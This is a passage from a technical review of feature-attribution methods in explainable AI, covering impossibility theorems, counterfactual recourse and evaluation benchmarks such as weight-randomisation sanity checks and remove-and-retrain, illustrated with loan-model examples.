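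Local approximation excludes more methods from the start, including guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM, DeepLIFT and three others. It also led to the prediction about zeros and noise, which could have failed. By Lakatos's standard, this is much better support for a framework than a list of the methods it can describe.

Even so, whether a method fits a framework doesn't prove it good or bad. DeepLIFT falls outside the local approximation framework but passes all three of Deng and colleagues' principles. Occlusion fits all three frameworks but still counts interactions twice. LRP had even more theoretical connections: Lundberg and Lee counted it among their additive methods, another group rewrote it as a modified gradient, and Deep Taylor Decomposition was supposed to derive its rules. None of these connections revealed that explanations from the z⁺ rule barely depend on the later layers.

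### Extending the family

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose a wider unification of feature attribution with *data attribution*, which scores each training example by its influence on the model, and *component attribution*, which scores internal parts such as neurons. Three research communities developed the three kinds of attribution mostly in isolation, but often used the same techniques.

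| Technique | Input features | Training data | Internal components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alter or remove items directly | Occlusion | Leave-one-out retraining | Causal tracing |
| Average over combinations | SHAP | Data Shapley | Neuron Shapley |
| Add up gradients along a path | Integrated Gradients | TracIn | Attribution path patching |
| Fit a linear model | LIME | Datamodels | COAR |

The parallels can save work, because a defect known in one community's methods may also be present in another's. Suppose the bank's training data contain the same loan twice. Leave-one-out retraining gives both copies a score near zero, even if together they matter a great deal, because the model barely changes when one copy is removed and the other remains. Occlusion makes the same error when either of two inputs is enough on its own. Data Shapley reduces this error, as the Shapley value does for features,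 by also measuring each copy's effect when the other is missing. This takes much more computation for data than for features, because the model must be retrained for each new combination of training examples.

Zhang and colleagues also hope that gaps in the classification will suggest new methods. For instance, they list no component method that uses second-order gradients, which measure how slopes change. Filling such a gap could be worthwhile, but the gap is not evidence that the new method would be faithful. The same applies to the 60 or more combinations that Covert and colleagues generated.

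The classification is also very permissive, because any function that assigns scores to features, examples or components qualifies. It groups methods by the calculation they use, so guided backpropagation is listed with the plain gradient under first-order gradient methods, despite its ad hoc extra step.

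## Theorems against relying on one general method

Defenders of a general method can easily answer the no-free-lunch theorem, because the neighbourhood where an explanation fails may be far from the input a user wants explained. Other theorems are harder to dismiss because they concern errors at that input. They also point to a remedy, since a user who first decides what she wants to know can often get a reliable answer with a simple method.

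### Two models with the same score

Suppose two models, f(x) = x and g(x) = 3x − 2x², each take a single input x, and we want to explain their outputs at x = 1 with a baseline of 0.

| | f(x) = x | g(x) = 3x − 2x² |
|---|---|---|
| Output at the baseline, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output at 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Attribution score of x | 1 | 1 |
| Output at 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.08 |
| Output at 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.88 |

With only one feature, completeness requires the score to equal the rise in output from the baseline. The Shapley value, Integrated Gradients and every other complete method therefore give x a score of 1 in both models. But a small increase in x raises f and lowers g. If x is an applicant's income and she asks whether earning slightly more would help, the right answer is yes for f and no for g. She can't tell from the score which model the bank uses.

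The score of 1 is correct in both cases, since each output rose by 1 from the baseline, but it isn't the answer to her question.

### No better than guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, turn this kind of example into a general result. They imagine a user who sees only the attribution scores and applies a rule to decide between two hypotheses, for instance that the output rises or that it falls with income near the applicant. They judge the rule by its specificity, the chance that it identifies a model whose output rises, and its sensitivity, the chance that it identifies one whose output falls. Each is calculated for the model of that kind on which the rule does worst.

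Someone who ignores the scores and tosses a coin gets 0.5 for both. Someone who always answers "rising" gets 1 and 0. For any method that is complete and linear, the theorem states that no rule can beat this:

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

The two models above show why. Suppose the user's rule gives "rising" with probability p when the score is 1. The rule is then right about f with probability p and about g with probability 1 − p, and the two probabilities add up to 1 for any p.

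The rest of the proof shows that we can build such a pair for any score and any two behaviours near the input. With a single baseline, we draw the behaviour we want near x = 1, choose the output at the baseline so that the difference between the outputs at x = 1 and the baseline equals the score we want, and connect the baseline to the drawn part with straight lines. With several features, the models in the proof depend on only one of them, and linearity lets us calculate its score as if it were the only input.

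The theorem depends on three conditions:

- The feature varies continuously, or at least takes more than a few values, and some of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood the user asks about. If the baseline is the training data, one example outside is enough.
- The model could be any member of a rich class, one that can combine the behaviour in question with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size qualify, but linear models don't.
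- The user relies on the scores alone.

The second condition can fail if the applicant knows more about the model. If she knows that the bank's model is linear, she can infer the slope from a score of 1, because g is no longer possible. The bank also rules out g if it trains its model so that the estimate never falls as income rises, but then she doesn't need the score to know the direction.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and trained models may be better behaved. Bilodeau and colleagues offer two replies to this objection. The first considers models of the form a·xⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution. They claim that for between a quarter and a half of these models, the sign of the score at x = 1 disagrees with the sign of the slope there. This claim requires a condition they don't state, such as a baseline that averages zero. With n = 2 and the baseline fixed at 0.8, the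 signs disagree for only about 2% of the models.

Their second reply is an experiment in which they trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard data sets, five of tables and three of images. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether attribution scores predicted the effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method did much better than guessing on the images. These tests favour local methods because they involve small changes, but they still show that the problem can arise with ordinary trained networks.

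The gradient also succeeds in the example above, since the slope at x = 1 is 1 for f and −1 for g. But it is reliable only for small enough changes, and how small depends on the model. For larger changes it can fail completely, as it did for the model that levels off.

People draw the inference that the theorem rules out. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials by Liu and colleagues, who took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival. The theorem doesn't strictly cover this case, because it needs a feature with more than a few values and a trial either applies a criterion or drops it. But the inference can also fail for yes-or-no features. In the earlier bank-fee example, having a guarantor scored zero because it raised the fee for some customers and lowered it for others.

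### Asking the model directly

Once the user has defined her question, she can often answer it by running the model on suitable inputs. Suppose the bank's estimate can't change by more than 1 percentage point for each £1,000 of income, and the applicant wants to know whether earning up to £10,000 more could change her estimate by at least 1 point. If it could, her estimate must differ from its present value over at least £1,000 of that range, because a smaller change in income can't move it by a full point.

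A random income from the range therefore has at least a 10% chance of revealing the change, and 44 random incomes have at least a 1 − 0.9⁴⁴ chance, or about 99%. If the estimate is the same throughout the range, no query will show a change.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove a general version of this result, assuming a known limit on how fast the output can change. Complete and linear methods still do no better than guessing when that limit is known. The drawback is that the number of queries needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten pixels that might contain a watermark, they estimate that about 20,000 queries would detect an effect more than 90% of the time. By comparison, KernelSHAP, which also queries the model, needs up to 50,000 outputs to explain one prediction with the settings in their experiment (500 combinations of features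 and 100 background examples).

Direct querying is general in the sense that it works on any model we can run and needs no access to the model's internal parts. But it can't start without a question. If nobody has said which outputs would count as an answer to "explain this decision", no number of queries will satisfy the request.

### Counterfactual recourse

Recourse is a change that a person can make to get a better decision. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) shows that this narrow purpose can be defined precisely. The user states a goal, such as reaching the bank's threshold or raising her estimate by a given amount. She also states which changes are possible (her age can only increase, for example) and how large they can be. A counterfactual explanation is the nearest permitted input that meets the goal.

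Suppose a bank adds an applicant's income and savings, both in thousands of pounds, and approves totals of at least 50. An applicant with an income of 30 and savings of 10 is 10 short. The nearest approved point in ordinary distance is an income of 35 and savings of 15. If she finds it twice as hard to save £1,000 as to earn £1,000 more a year, we can count changes in savings double when measuring distance, and the nearest point becomes an income of 38 and savings of 12.

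The measure of distance is a free parameter, and the choice of measure changes the advice. But like a baseline, it has a meaning the applicant can state beforehand, which here is how hard each change would be for her. Anyone can then check that no closer application would be approved.

Counterfactual recourse therefore serves a narrow purpose but can handle a wide range of models, and its steps follow from its target. It is of little use for other purposes. For example, an auditor who wants to know whether a loan model uses postcodes will learn little from the easiest way for one applicant to get a loan.

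### Useful advice and stable advice

Many people also want explanations to be robust, so that a tiny change in the input can't cause a large change in the explanation. This is partly for fairness, since similar applicants should get similar advice. Fokkema and colleagues prove that robustness can conflict with recourse. They call an attribution method *recourse sensitive* if, whenever a change that meets the user's goal is within reach, the method's scores give the direction of such a change. For every reasonable goal, there is some continuous model for which no attribution method can be both recourse sensitive and robust.

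A model as simple as f(x) = x² is enough to show this. Suppose everyone wants to raise the output by at least 1 and can change x by at most 2. People with x above 0.75 can succeed only by raising x, and people with x below −0.75 only by lowering it. For people in between, either direction works.

A useful score must therefore be positive above 0.75 and negative below −0.75. If it never jumps, it must be zero somewhere in between, and at that point it gives no direction, even though a person there could succeed by moving either way. SmoothGrad's score is 2x, which never jumps, so it gives no direction at x = 0. Counterfactual explanations always give a useful direction, but that direction jumps at x = 0, from down at −0.01 to up at 0.01.

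The theorem's assumptions are mild. The goal must depend only on the model's output before and after the change, and making no change must not always be enough to meet it. There must also be a line of possible inputs, longer than the distance a person can move, along which people may move freely. The most important assumption is that the method must give each person a single direction, which is easy to overlook because it seems natural.

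Giving people several options weakens the conflict, since everyone near zero could be told that both directions work. The conflict also disappears if the approved inputs form a convex region, meaning that the straight line between any two approved inputs stays inside it. Each applicant then has a unique nearest approved point, and the advice changes smoothly from one applicant to the next. The bank's model that adds income and savings meets this condition, but most neural networks do not.

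Fokkema and colleagues conclude that usefulness should come first when the purpose is recourse. That judgement is reasonable, but it covers only one purpose. No explanation method can always be both robust and actionable, so no method can always satisfy a checklist that requires both.

### Explanations simpler than the model

In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) uses information theory to derive a different limit. He treats an explanation as a function that approximates the model, and he measures a function's complexity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the same outputs. He proves that any explanation significantly simpler than the model must differ from it on at least one input.

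The proof is short. If the explanation matched the model everywhere, the short program for the explanation would also compute the model. The model would then be as simple as the explanation, which contradicts the assumption that the model is more complex.

The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions and is easy to overinterpret. It concerns the complexity of what the model computes, not the size of its network. For example, a network with a billion parameters that approves everyone who earns over £20,000 has a one-line explanation with no errors.

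The theorem also doesn't quantify how wrong an explanation is. If the model follows the £20,000 rule for all but one of a million possible applications, the rule is a wrong explanation only for that one. The theorem also allows an explanation that is exact near one applicant and wrong elsewhere. Nobody can apply it to a particular model by calculation, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general.

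Many explanations fall outside the theorem because they aren't meant to reproduce the model. A score of −30 for income describes one comparison, and a counterfactual describes one alternative application. Both can be exactly right and much simpler than the model.

### Is task-agnostic explanation a myth?

Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, argues that existing methods do not reliably explain models for every task. Her evidence is the history of methods for pictures, text and graphs (data about connected items). In all three, she finds that researchers present a method in a simple setting, others show that it fails some test, and later tests give conflicting results about when it works.

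Her best case is attention, the mechanism a language model uses to weight some words more heavily than others. People began to treat these weights as measures of each word's importance. In 2019 Jain and Wallace found that very different weights often led to nearly the same prediction, and concluded that attention is not explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that those tests did not support such a strong conclusion. Vashishth and colleagues then pointed out that both sides had used a single type of language task, and argued that attention explains more in other types. If they are right, much of the dispute was about a question whose answer depends on the task.

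Theorems can rule out a better task-agnostic method, at least for one meaning of "task-agnostic", whereas case histories can only show that existing methods have disappointed people. A single explanation that answered every question about a model's outputs would let us find the output for any input. By Rao's argument, such an explanation could not be significantly simpler than the model. A short explanation of a complex model must leave some questions unanswered, so someone has to decide which questions it should answer.

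"One general method" can also mean a procedure that accepts many different questions and answers each one separately. None of these theorems rules that out. Direct querying is a basic example, limited mainly by the compute it requires. No single output serves every purpose, but many users treat SHAP scores as if they did.

### Causal models as a common ground truth

Karimi (2026) argues in *Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise* that the causal model of the relevant system is the ground truth for explanation, although it is hard to find. This contradicts the common view that explanation has no ground truth. A causal model lists the variables, gives an equation for how each one depends on its causes, and assigns probabilities to the outside factors. We can use it to calculate what we would observe, what would happen if we changed something, and what would have happened in a particular case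 if something had been different.

Karimi sorts questions about AI into six types, with two types each for the data, the model and individual decisions. His first theorem is that the true causal model is sufficient to answer all six, if it has no loops and no unmeasured common causes. His second is that the true causal model is also necessary, because any other causal model gives a wrong answer for at least one type.

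Both proofs rely heavily on how Karimi sets up the problem. He defines a correct answer as one that matches the true causal model, so that model's answers are correct by definition. For the second theorem, he assumes that any two different causal models disagree on at least one of the six questions, which is most of what he needs to prove. He anticipates the charge of circularity and replies that the theorems define an ideal to approximate, much as statisticians compare real classifiers with the best possible one. The theorems can fairly be used this way, but defining an ideal is not evidence that explanations fail without it.

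The two-model example is a better test of his position because the formula g(x) = 3x − 2x² is the complete ground truth about how that model turns its input into its output. The output rose by 1 from the baseline, and it would fall if x increased. Both facts are true, and knowing the formula doesn't settle which one to report.

Researchers who agree on causality can also disagree about method. Janzing and colleagues argued on causal grounds for changing features independently of one another, because that isolates what the model does with each. Karimi criticizes LIME on causal grounds for changing features independently, because that ignores how the features arise in the world. Both arguments are sound, but Janzing and colleagues are concerned with the bank's program, while Karimi is concerned with the lives of its applicants.

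Karimi concedes much of this. He accepts that how much causal knowledge an explanation needs depends on the user's objective, that associations may be enough for someone who only wants to spot patterns, and that no single choice of variables is correct for everyone. With these concessions, his position is compatible with Chaszczewicz's, because there can be one set of facts about a system but no single summary of them that suits every task.

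His argument is strongest for recourse, where the applicant has to act in the world. Suppose the bank that adds income and savings tells her to earn £10,000 more, which would raise her total from 40 to 50. If the better-paid job requires a car that costs £4,000, her savings fall from 10 to 6 and her total is only 46, so the bank refuses her again. The advice failed even though the explanation of the bank's model was correct. To give good advice, we need to know how her income affects her savings, which we can't learn by querying the bank's model.

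This makes it even more important to define the task. Predicting what the model would output for an altered loan application requires only the model, but telling the applicant what she should do to get the loan also requires some causal knowledge about her circumstances. A counterfactual method that is exact for the prediction may therefore give her bad advice.

### Methods with no stated target

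An impossibility theorem doesn't apply to a method that lacks the properties the theorem assumes, so these theorems don't justify ad hoc methods. Bilodeau and colleagues' result applies only to methods that are complete and linear, so it doesn't cover guided backpropagation. It also doesn't cover scores that count the letters in each feature's name, yet those scores can't distinguish f from g any better than the Shapley value can.

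The successful alternatives in this literature all start from a precise question. Querying works because the user has said which change in the output would matter to her, and counterfactual recourse works because she has stated her goal and the changes she can make. A developer who builds a method for one hospital or bank can fairly tell critics that no general method answers every question, but he still has to say which question his method answers and show that its answers are right.

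## Experiments that compare derived and heuristic methods

If deriving a method from a theory makes it more trustworthy, derived methods should do better than heuristic ones in tests. Good tests are hard to design because nobody knows the correct explanation of a large network beforehand. Researchers therefore check for properties that any correct explanation must have, such as changing when the network changes. Most of these tests use image networks, for which people display the attribution scores as a picture called a saliency map.

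Early developers mostly judged saliency maps by eye. One method, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. Chaszczewicz notes that its developers followed earlier work in comparing maps visually, because they had no ground truth to measure against.

### Randomising the network's weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed a test that doesn't require knowing the correct explanation. The test replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers and compares the network's saliency maps before and after. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that stays the same can't be explaining what the original network learned.

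The largest experiment in "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" used Inception v3, a network trained on over a million labelled photographs from ImageNet, and randomised its weights in 17 steps, working back from the output layer. The paper also tested smaller networks that recognise handwritten digits or items of clothing. A second experiment shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 8, and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels.

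The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Grad-CAM uses the gradient to weight the activity in the network's last convolutional layer and shows the result as a coarse heat map. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps hardly changed. They also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network. An outline of a bird looks like a good reason for the answer "bird", which may be why many people found these maps convincing.

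Integrated Gradients, the method with the strongest theoretical support in the study, had mixed results. Randomising the top layers scrambled the signs of its scores, and the rank correlation between the old and new scores fell to about zero almost at once. But the bird in the image was still visible in the maps after several more randomisation steps, and the correlation between the scores' absolute values stayed much higher.

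The baseline helps explain why. With a black baseline, black pixels always score zero, so the shape of a white digit on a black background shows up in the scores even when the network has learned nothing. People can therefore misread a picture of the scores even when the scores satisfy the axioms.

### Why guided backpropagation fails

Guided backpropagation differs from the ordinary gradient only in discarding negative signals as they pass back through the network. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) proved in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that this step makes the guided map approximately reproduce the input image, whichever class the user asks about. The proof applies to a three-layer convolutional network with random weights and enough filters (small sets of weights that the network applies to every patch of the image).

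To see how this happens, suppose a patch of two pixels has values (1, 0) and the network has many copies of each of four filters: (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). ReLU units pass on only positive numbers, so only the copies of (1, 1) and (1, −1) respond to this patch. The next layer gives each copy a random positive or negative weight. Guided backpropagation keeps only the copies with positive weights, so the two filters contribute about equally and their sum points in the direction of the patch, (1, 0). The ordinary gradient also keeps the copies with negative weights, so most of the contributions cancel and only noise remains.

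Training makes the copy less complete, because the convolutional layers learn to drop some patches, such as those without edges. But in VGG-16, a trained image network, Nie and colleagues found that the guided maps computed from different units just above the convolutional layers were almost the same. The layers that choose between classes therefore have little effect on the map. When the researchers kept the trained convolutional layers and randomised everything above them, the guided map looked almost the same as for the fully trained network.

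They also compared maps for two randomly chosen classes on each of 10,000 pictures. The gradient maps differed far more between the two classes than the guided maps did. In another test, they altered a picture of a panda so slightly that a person would still see a panda, but the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed greatly, while the guided map barely changed.

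The same defect affects methods with more theory behind them. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019), the source of the earlier result about the z⁺ rule, used three networks to test eight methods that alter the backward pass. Only DeepLIFT reliably responded to the later layers. Guided backpropagation failed, but so did Deep Taylor Decomposition, the usual forms of LRP, and PatternAttribution, which tries to separate signal from noise in each unit's input.

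To measure the problem, Sixt and colleagues put two unrelated random signals into a late layer and passed each back with the same method. If the method preserves information from late layers, the two results should differ. For the failing methods, the results mostly pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 (1 means identical directions).

DeepLIFT avoids this failure because it lets positive and negative contributions influence each other during the backward pass. Sixt and colleagues predicted that DeepLIFT would fail too without this mixing, and it did when they removed it. They also confirmed a bug in Adebayo and colleagues' code that had kept guided backpropagation's maps identical even after randomisation reached the early layers. Guided backpropagation responds to early layers, as Nie and colleagues' theory implies. The bug did not cause its insensitivity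 to late layers.

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that theories of this kind only describe known behaviour and can't predict anything new. This seems unfair to Sixt and colleagues, whose prediction about DeepLIFT could have turned out wrong. The 2025 paper proposes that these maps show which input information the network used rather than score the pixels. That may partly explain why such methods have sometimes helped people find spurious correlations despite failing the randomisation test.

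### Objections to the randomisation test

A map can stay the same even when the method is not at fault. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a handwritten digit is usually the only thing in its picture. The correct map for a trained network highlights the digit, and so does a map that merely copies the picture, so we learn little about the method if the two look alike. The task is a confounder because it determines both what the network learns and which pictures the researchers explain.

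They built tasks in which a correct map would look different from a copy:

- They deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to say whether a digit was complete.
- They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to a picture of a digit, and trained one network to name the addition and another to name the digit.
- They placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and let only the espresso determine the label. The trained network was right about 77% of the time.

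In all three tasks, the guided backpropagation maps for trained networks looked clearly different from those for random networks. In the tasks with two objects, the maps for trained networks highlighted the object that mattered. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the randomisation test gives no reason to prefer the plain gradient to guided backpropagation.

Yona and Greenfeld's evidence supports this conclusion about the test, but it doesn't show that guided backpropagation is sound. They judged example maps by eye, and they compared trained networks with wholly random ones. They did not repeat the experiments in which Nie and colleagues changed only the class or the later layers. A network that has to ignore baboons can learn to filter them out in its convolutional layers, and guided backpropagation does respond to changes in those layers. It can therefore show what the convolutional layers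 let through without showing what the network then does with it.

Alexander Binder and colleagues, in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), criticise randomising a model's layers from the output down. Binder had helped to develop LRP, several forms of which fail such tests, but the practice does have a weakness. While only the top layers are random, the lower ones respond to the image exactly as before, so even a faithful map might keep some of its shape. A large change in the map doesn't prove that a method is good either, because a method that drew new random scores every time would pass the test without explaining anything.

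### Removing pixels and retraining

Another way to test whether the pixels with the highest scores matter is to grey them out and count how many more mistakes the network makes. The extra mistakes may occur because those pixels matter, or because the network has never seen greyed-out pictures and they look strange to it. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured the second effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they removed a random 90% of the pixels from ImageNet pictures, accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. A new network trained on such pictures reached 63.5%.

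Their benchmark, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), therefore retrains every time:

1. Use an explanation method to rank the pixels of every training and test picture.
2. Replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered pictures and measure their accuracy on altered test pictures.

Removing the pixels that a good method scores highest should make accuracy fall steeply, because those pixels carry the information. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 ways of scoring pixels on three collections of photographs, training five new ResNet-50 networks for each combination. They also included a random ranking and an edge detector, neither of which uses the network. The table shows the percentage accuracy after removing the top 90% of pixels from pictures of food and of birds.

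| Ranking | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 84.5 | 66.7 |
| Random | 68.4 | 38.1 |
| Edge detector | 69.6 | 44.3 |
| Plain gradient | 78.4 | 56.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 80.9 | 60.3 |
| Guided backpropagation | 75.7 | 59.8 |
| SmoothGrad | 83.1 | 65.0 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 8.3 | 12.4 |
| VarGrad | 15.7 | 9.2 |

Integrated Gradients did worse than a random ranking on both. The best methods were SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares each noisy gradient before averaging, and VarGrad, which takes the variance of the noisy gradients. Hooker and colleagues describe SmoothGrad-Squared as an unpublished variant that was the default in SmoothGrad's software, and acknowledge that there is little theory about what such averages measure.

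The function f(x) = x² at x = 0 shows part of the reason. Its gradient is −1 at x = −0.5 and +1 at x = 0.5. SmoothGrad averages these to 0, as if x didn't matter. The average of the squares is 1, and so is the variance. Squaring therefore finds features whose effect changes sign nearby. A mathematical analysis of VarGrad by Junghoon Seo and colleagues, which Adebayo and colleagues cite, likewise found that it captures higher-order derivatives. The theory came after the method, but it describes something the method does.

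Integrated Gradients did badly on the benchmark, but Hooker and colleagues' own figures suggest that this is not because it picks unimportant pixels. In a reverse experiment, they kept only the 10% of pixels that each method ranked highest and removed the rest, so a good method should keep accuracy high. On Food 101, networks trained on the pixels chosen by Integrated Gradients reached 82.4% accuracy, compared with 68.1% for a random 10% and about 73% for SmoothGrad-Squared.

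The signs of the scores probably explain much of this. Removing the top 90% leaves the lowest-ranked 10%, which for Integrated Gradients are the pixels with the most negative scores. A pixel that strongly lowers the output is also important to the network, but a ranking by signed score puts it last. Networks trained on these lowest-ranked pixels still reached 80.9%, so both ends of the ranking held more information than a random selection. When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores to remove the signs before ranking, the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation all did slightly better than random. It is therefore fairer to call Integrated Gradients "hardly better than random" than "worse than random", but that is still a poor result for a method derived from axioms.

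The text and the figures also differ on a smaller point. Hooker and colleagues write that these three methods did worse than random at every level of removal. But with only the top 10% removed from the bird pictures, accuracy was 58.5% for guided backpropagation and 60.1% for the random ranking, so the heuristic method did better than the random ranking.

The benchmark has other problems:

- *It tests a different network.* The retrained network is not the one that the method explained. If two pixels carry the same information and the original network used only one, removing that pixel costs a new network nothing, even though the explanation was right. Hooker and colleagues try to detect such cases by removing pixels in several stages.
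- *The holes can carry information.* If a method removes exactly the pixels that show a bird, it leaves a bird-shaped hole, and a new network can learn to recognise the hole.
- *It favours blurry maps.* *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias of this kind in ROAR and in ROAD, a related benchmark.

One experiment shows the bias towards blur directly. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran the benchmark on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures, and Grad-CAM did slightly better than the paper's own method, InputIBA. The researchers suspected that smoothness was the reason. When they smoothed InputIBA's maps, its results rose to about Grad-CAM's level. Smoothing adds no information about the network, so some of the difference between methods must come from how their maps look. SmoothGrad-Squared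 may also benefit from this bias, since Hooker and colleagues observed that it tends to remove whole objects, while the weaker methods remove scattered pixels.

Other studies have also found that Integrated Gradients performs poorly. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, accuracy with Integrated Gradients didn't fall until 70% of the pixels had been removed, and the same was true for DeepSHAP and guided backpropagation. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) found that Grad-CAM did well on the same images and that Integrated Gradients did not, despite satisfying its axioms. Both papers promoted rival methods, but their results agree with those of Hooker and colleagues, who were not promoting one.

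### Credit for a column that predicts nothing

Another approach is to construct data for which everyone knows the answer. The simplest case involves two columns. Suppose a loan form asks for total income last year (x1) and for any one-off bonus included in it (x2). Write s for regular pay and d for the bonus:

x1 = s + d and x2 = d

If only regular pay predicts repayment, the bank's best model is x1 − x2, which equals s exactly. This model gives the bonus a weight of −1, although the bonus alone does not predict repayment. Statisticians call such a column a *suppressor* because the model uses it to remove noise from another column. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) generalizes this example and notes that the problem affects common explanation methods as well as the weights of linear models.

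Suppose regular pay and bonuses are independent and normally distributed, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. An applicant has average pay and a large bonus, so s = 0, d = 2, and both columns contain a 2. The model outputs 0 for her, which is the average.

| Method | Total income, x1 | Bonus, x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline | 2 | −2 |
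| Shapley value, interventional rule | 2 | −2 |
| Shapley value, conditional rule | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Activation pattern | 1 | 0 |

Even the conditional rule, which fills in missing features realistically, gives credit to the bonus. Knowing only the bonus doesn't change the expected output. But someone who knows only that total income is 2 would guess that half of it is regular pay and expect an output of 1. Learning the bonus then lowers the expected output to 0. The bonus's credit is the average of these two changes, 0 and −1, which is −0.5.

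The last row answers another question, namely how each column varies with the signal that the model extracts. For weights w, the pattern is

pattern = (covariance of the columns × w) ÷ (variance of the model's output)

The covariance matrix here has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). Multiplying it by w = (1, −1) gives (1, 0), and the variance of the output is 1, so the pattern is also (1, 0), with a value of zero for the bonus.

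Stefan Haufe and colleagues raised this issue for brain imaging, where people had used the weights of linear models to judge which signals mattered. Haufe, Rick Wilming and colleagues later tested explanation methods on data with suppressor variables in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), then analyzed the problem mathematically in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023). *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) states that various popular attribution methods systematically assign importance to suppressors, and treats this as a defect because a feature with no statistical association with the target should get none.

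Whether it is a defect depends on what the user wants to know. A developer who asks which columns the model uses should be told that it uses the bonus. If the applicant reported the same total income but a bonus larger by 1, the model's output for her would fall by 1, so a score of zero for the bonus would be unfaithful to the model.

Retraining would also support the developer. A new model trained on both columns predicts regular pay without error. Without the bonus column, the best model has a mean squared error of 0.5, and without the income column it has an error of 1. The remove-and-retrain test would therefore count the bonus as informative, while a suppressor benchmark would count any credit given to it as a mistake, even though both tests are presented as measures of importance.

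Other users would draw false conclusions from the developer's answer. *Explainable AI needs formalization* describes several:

- A loan officer who knows that bonuses don't predict repayment may conclude that the model is faulty, although it is the best possible one.
- A counterfactual explanation may recommend a smaller bonus. In practice, an applicant who gave up her bonus would also lower her total income by the same amount, and her output wouldn't change.
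- If a protected attribute such as ethnicity gets credit, the model may only be using it to remove its influence from other columns.

Sarpong and Commey trace many failures of attribution methods to people asking questions the methods weren't designed to answer. This explanation fits suppressors well, because Shapley scores and activation patterns have precise but different targets, so calculating them more accurately won't make them agree.

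### Disagreement among methods and among tests

Different methods often give different explanations of the same prediction. Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues named this the disagreement problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Of the people they interviewed, 84% said they had encountered it in their everyday work. Using only derived methods would not remove the problem, because two of them, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value, can also disagree.

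*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanations from different methods agree. This could make explanations less confusing, but agreement is weak evidence that they are faithful. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline and gradient times input agree about every black pixel, even in a network that has learned nothing. Chaszczewicz cites a similar point by Neely and colleagues, who found little correlation among a range of attribution methods and argued that testing a method by its agreement with another assumes that the other is nearly perfect.

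Tests of explanation methods often conflict, which limits how well they can settle disagreements. In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) compared 17 methods on 20 metrics using a benchmark called LATEC, which takes account of the network's design and the kind of input data. The benchmark produced 326,000 saliency maps and 378,000 scores. They report a high risk that conflicting metrics make rankings unreliable, and propose a more robust way to evaluate methods.

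They also criticise earlier studies for relying on one or a few metrics. A developer who can choose among twenty metrics can report only the most favourable one, just as a developer who tries twenty settings can report only the best result. The chosen metric can also favour a method for reasons unrelated to faithfulness, as Han and colleagues showed in their tests with zeros and noise.

Even the same test can rank methods differently on different datasets. SmoothGrad-Squared can average squared gradients or squared guided-backpropagation scores. The gradient version did better on Food 101, where it reduced accuracy to 8.3%, compared with 25% for the guided version. It did worse on Birdsnap, where it reduced accuracy to 12.4%, compared with 5.2% for the guided version.

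### How well grounding predicts test results

| Method | Basis | Weight randomisation | Remove and retrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | Axioms | Signs change but the picture stays visible | Worse than random, slightly better once squared |
| Plain gradient | A defined quantity, the slope | Passes | Worse than random, slightly better once squared |
| Grad-CAM | Gradient with heuristic steps | Passes | Good on CIFAR-10 |
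| Guided backpropagation | Gradient with a heuristic step | Fails on standard tasks | Mostly worse than random, slightly better once squared |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | Gradient with heuristic steps | Not among the published results above | Far better than random |

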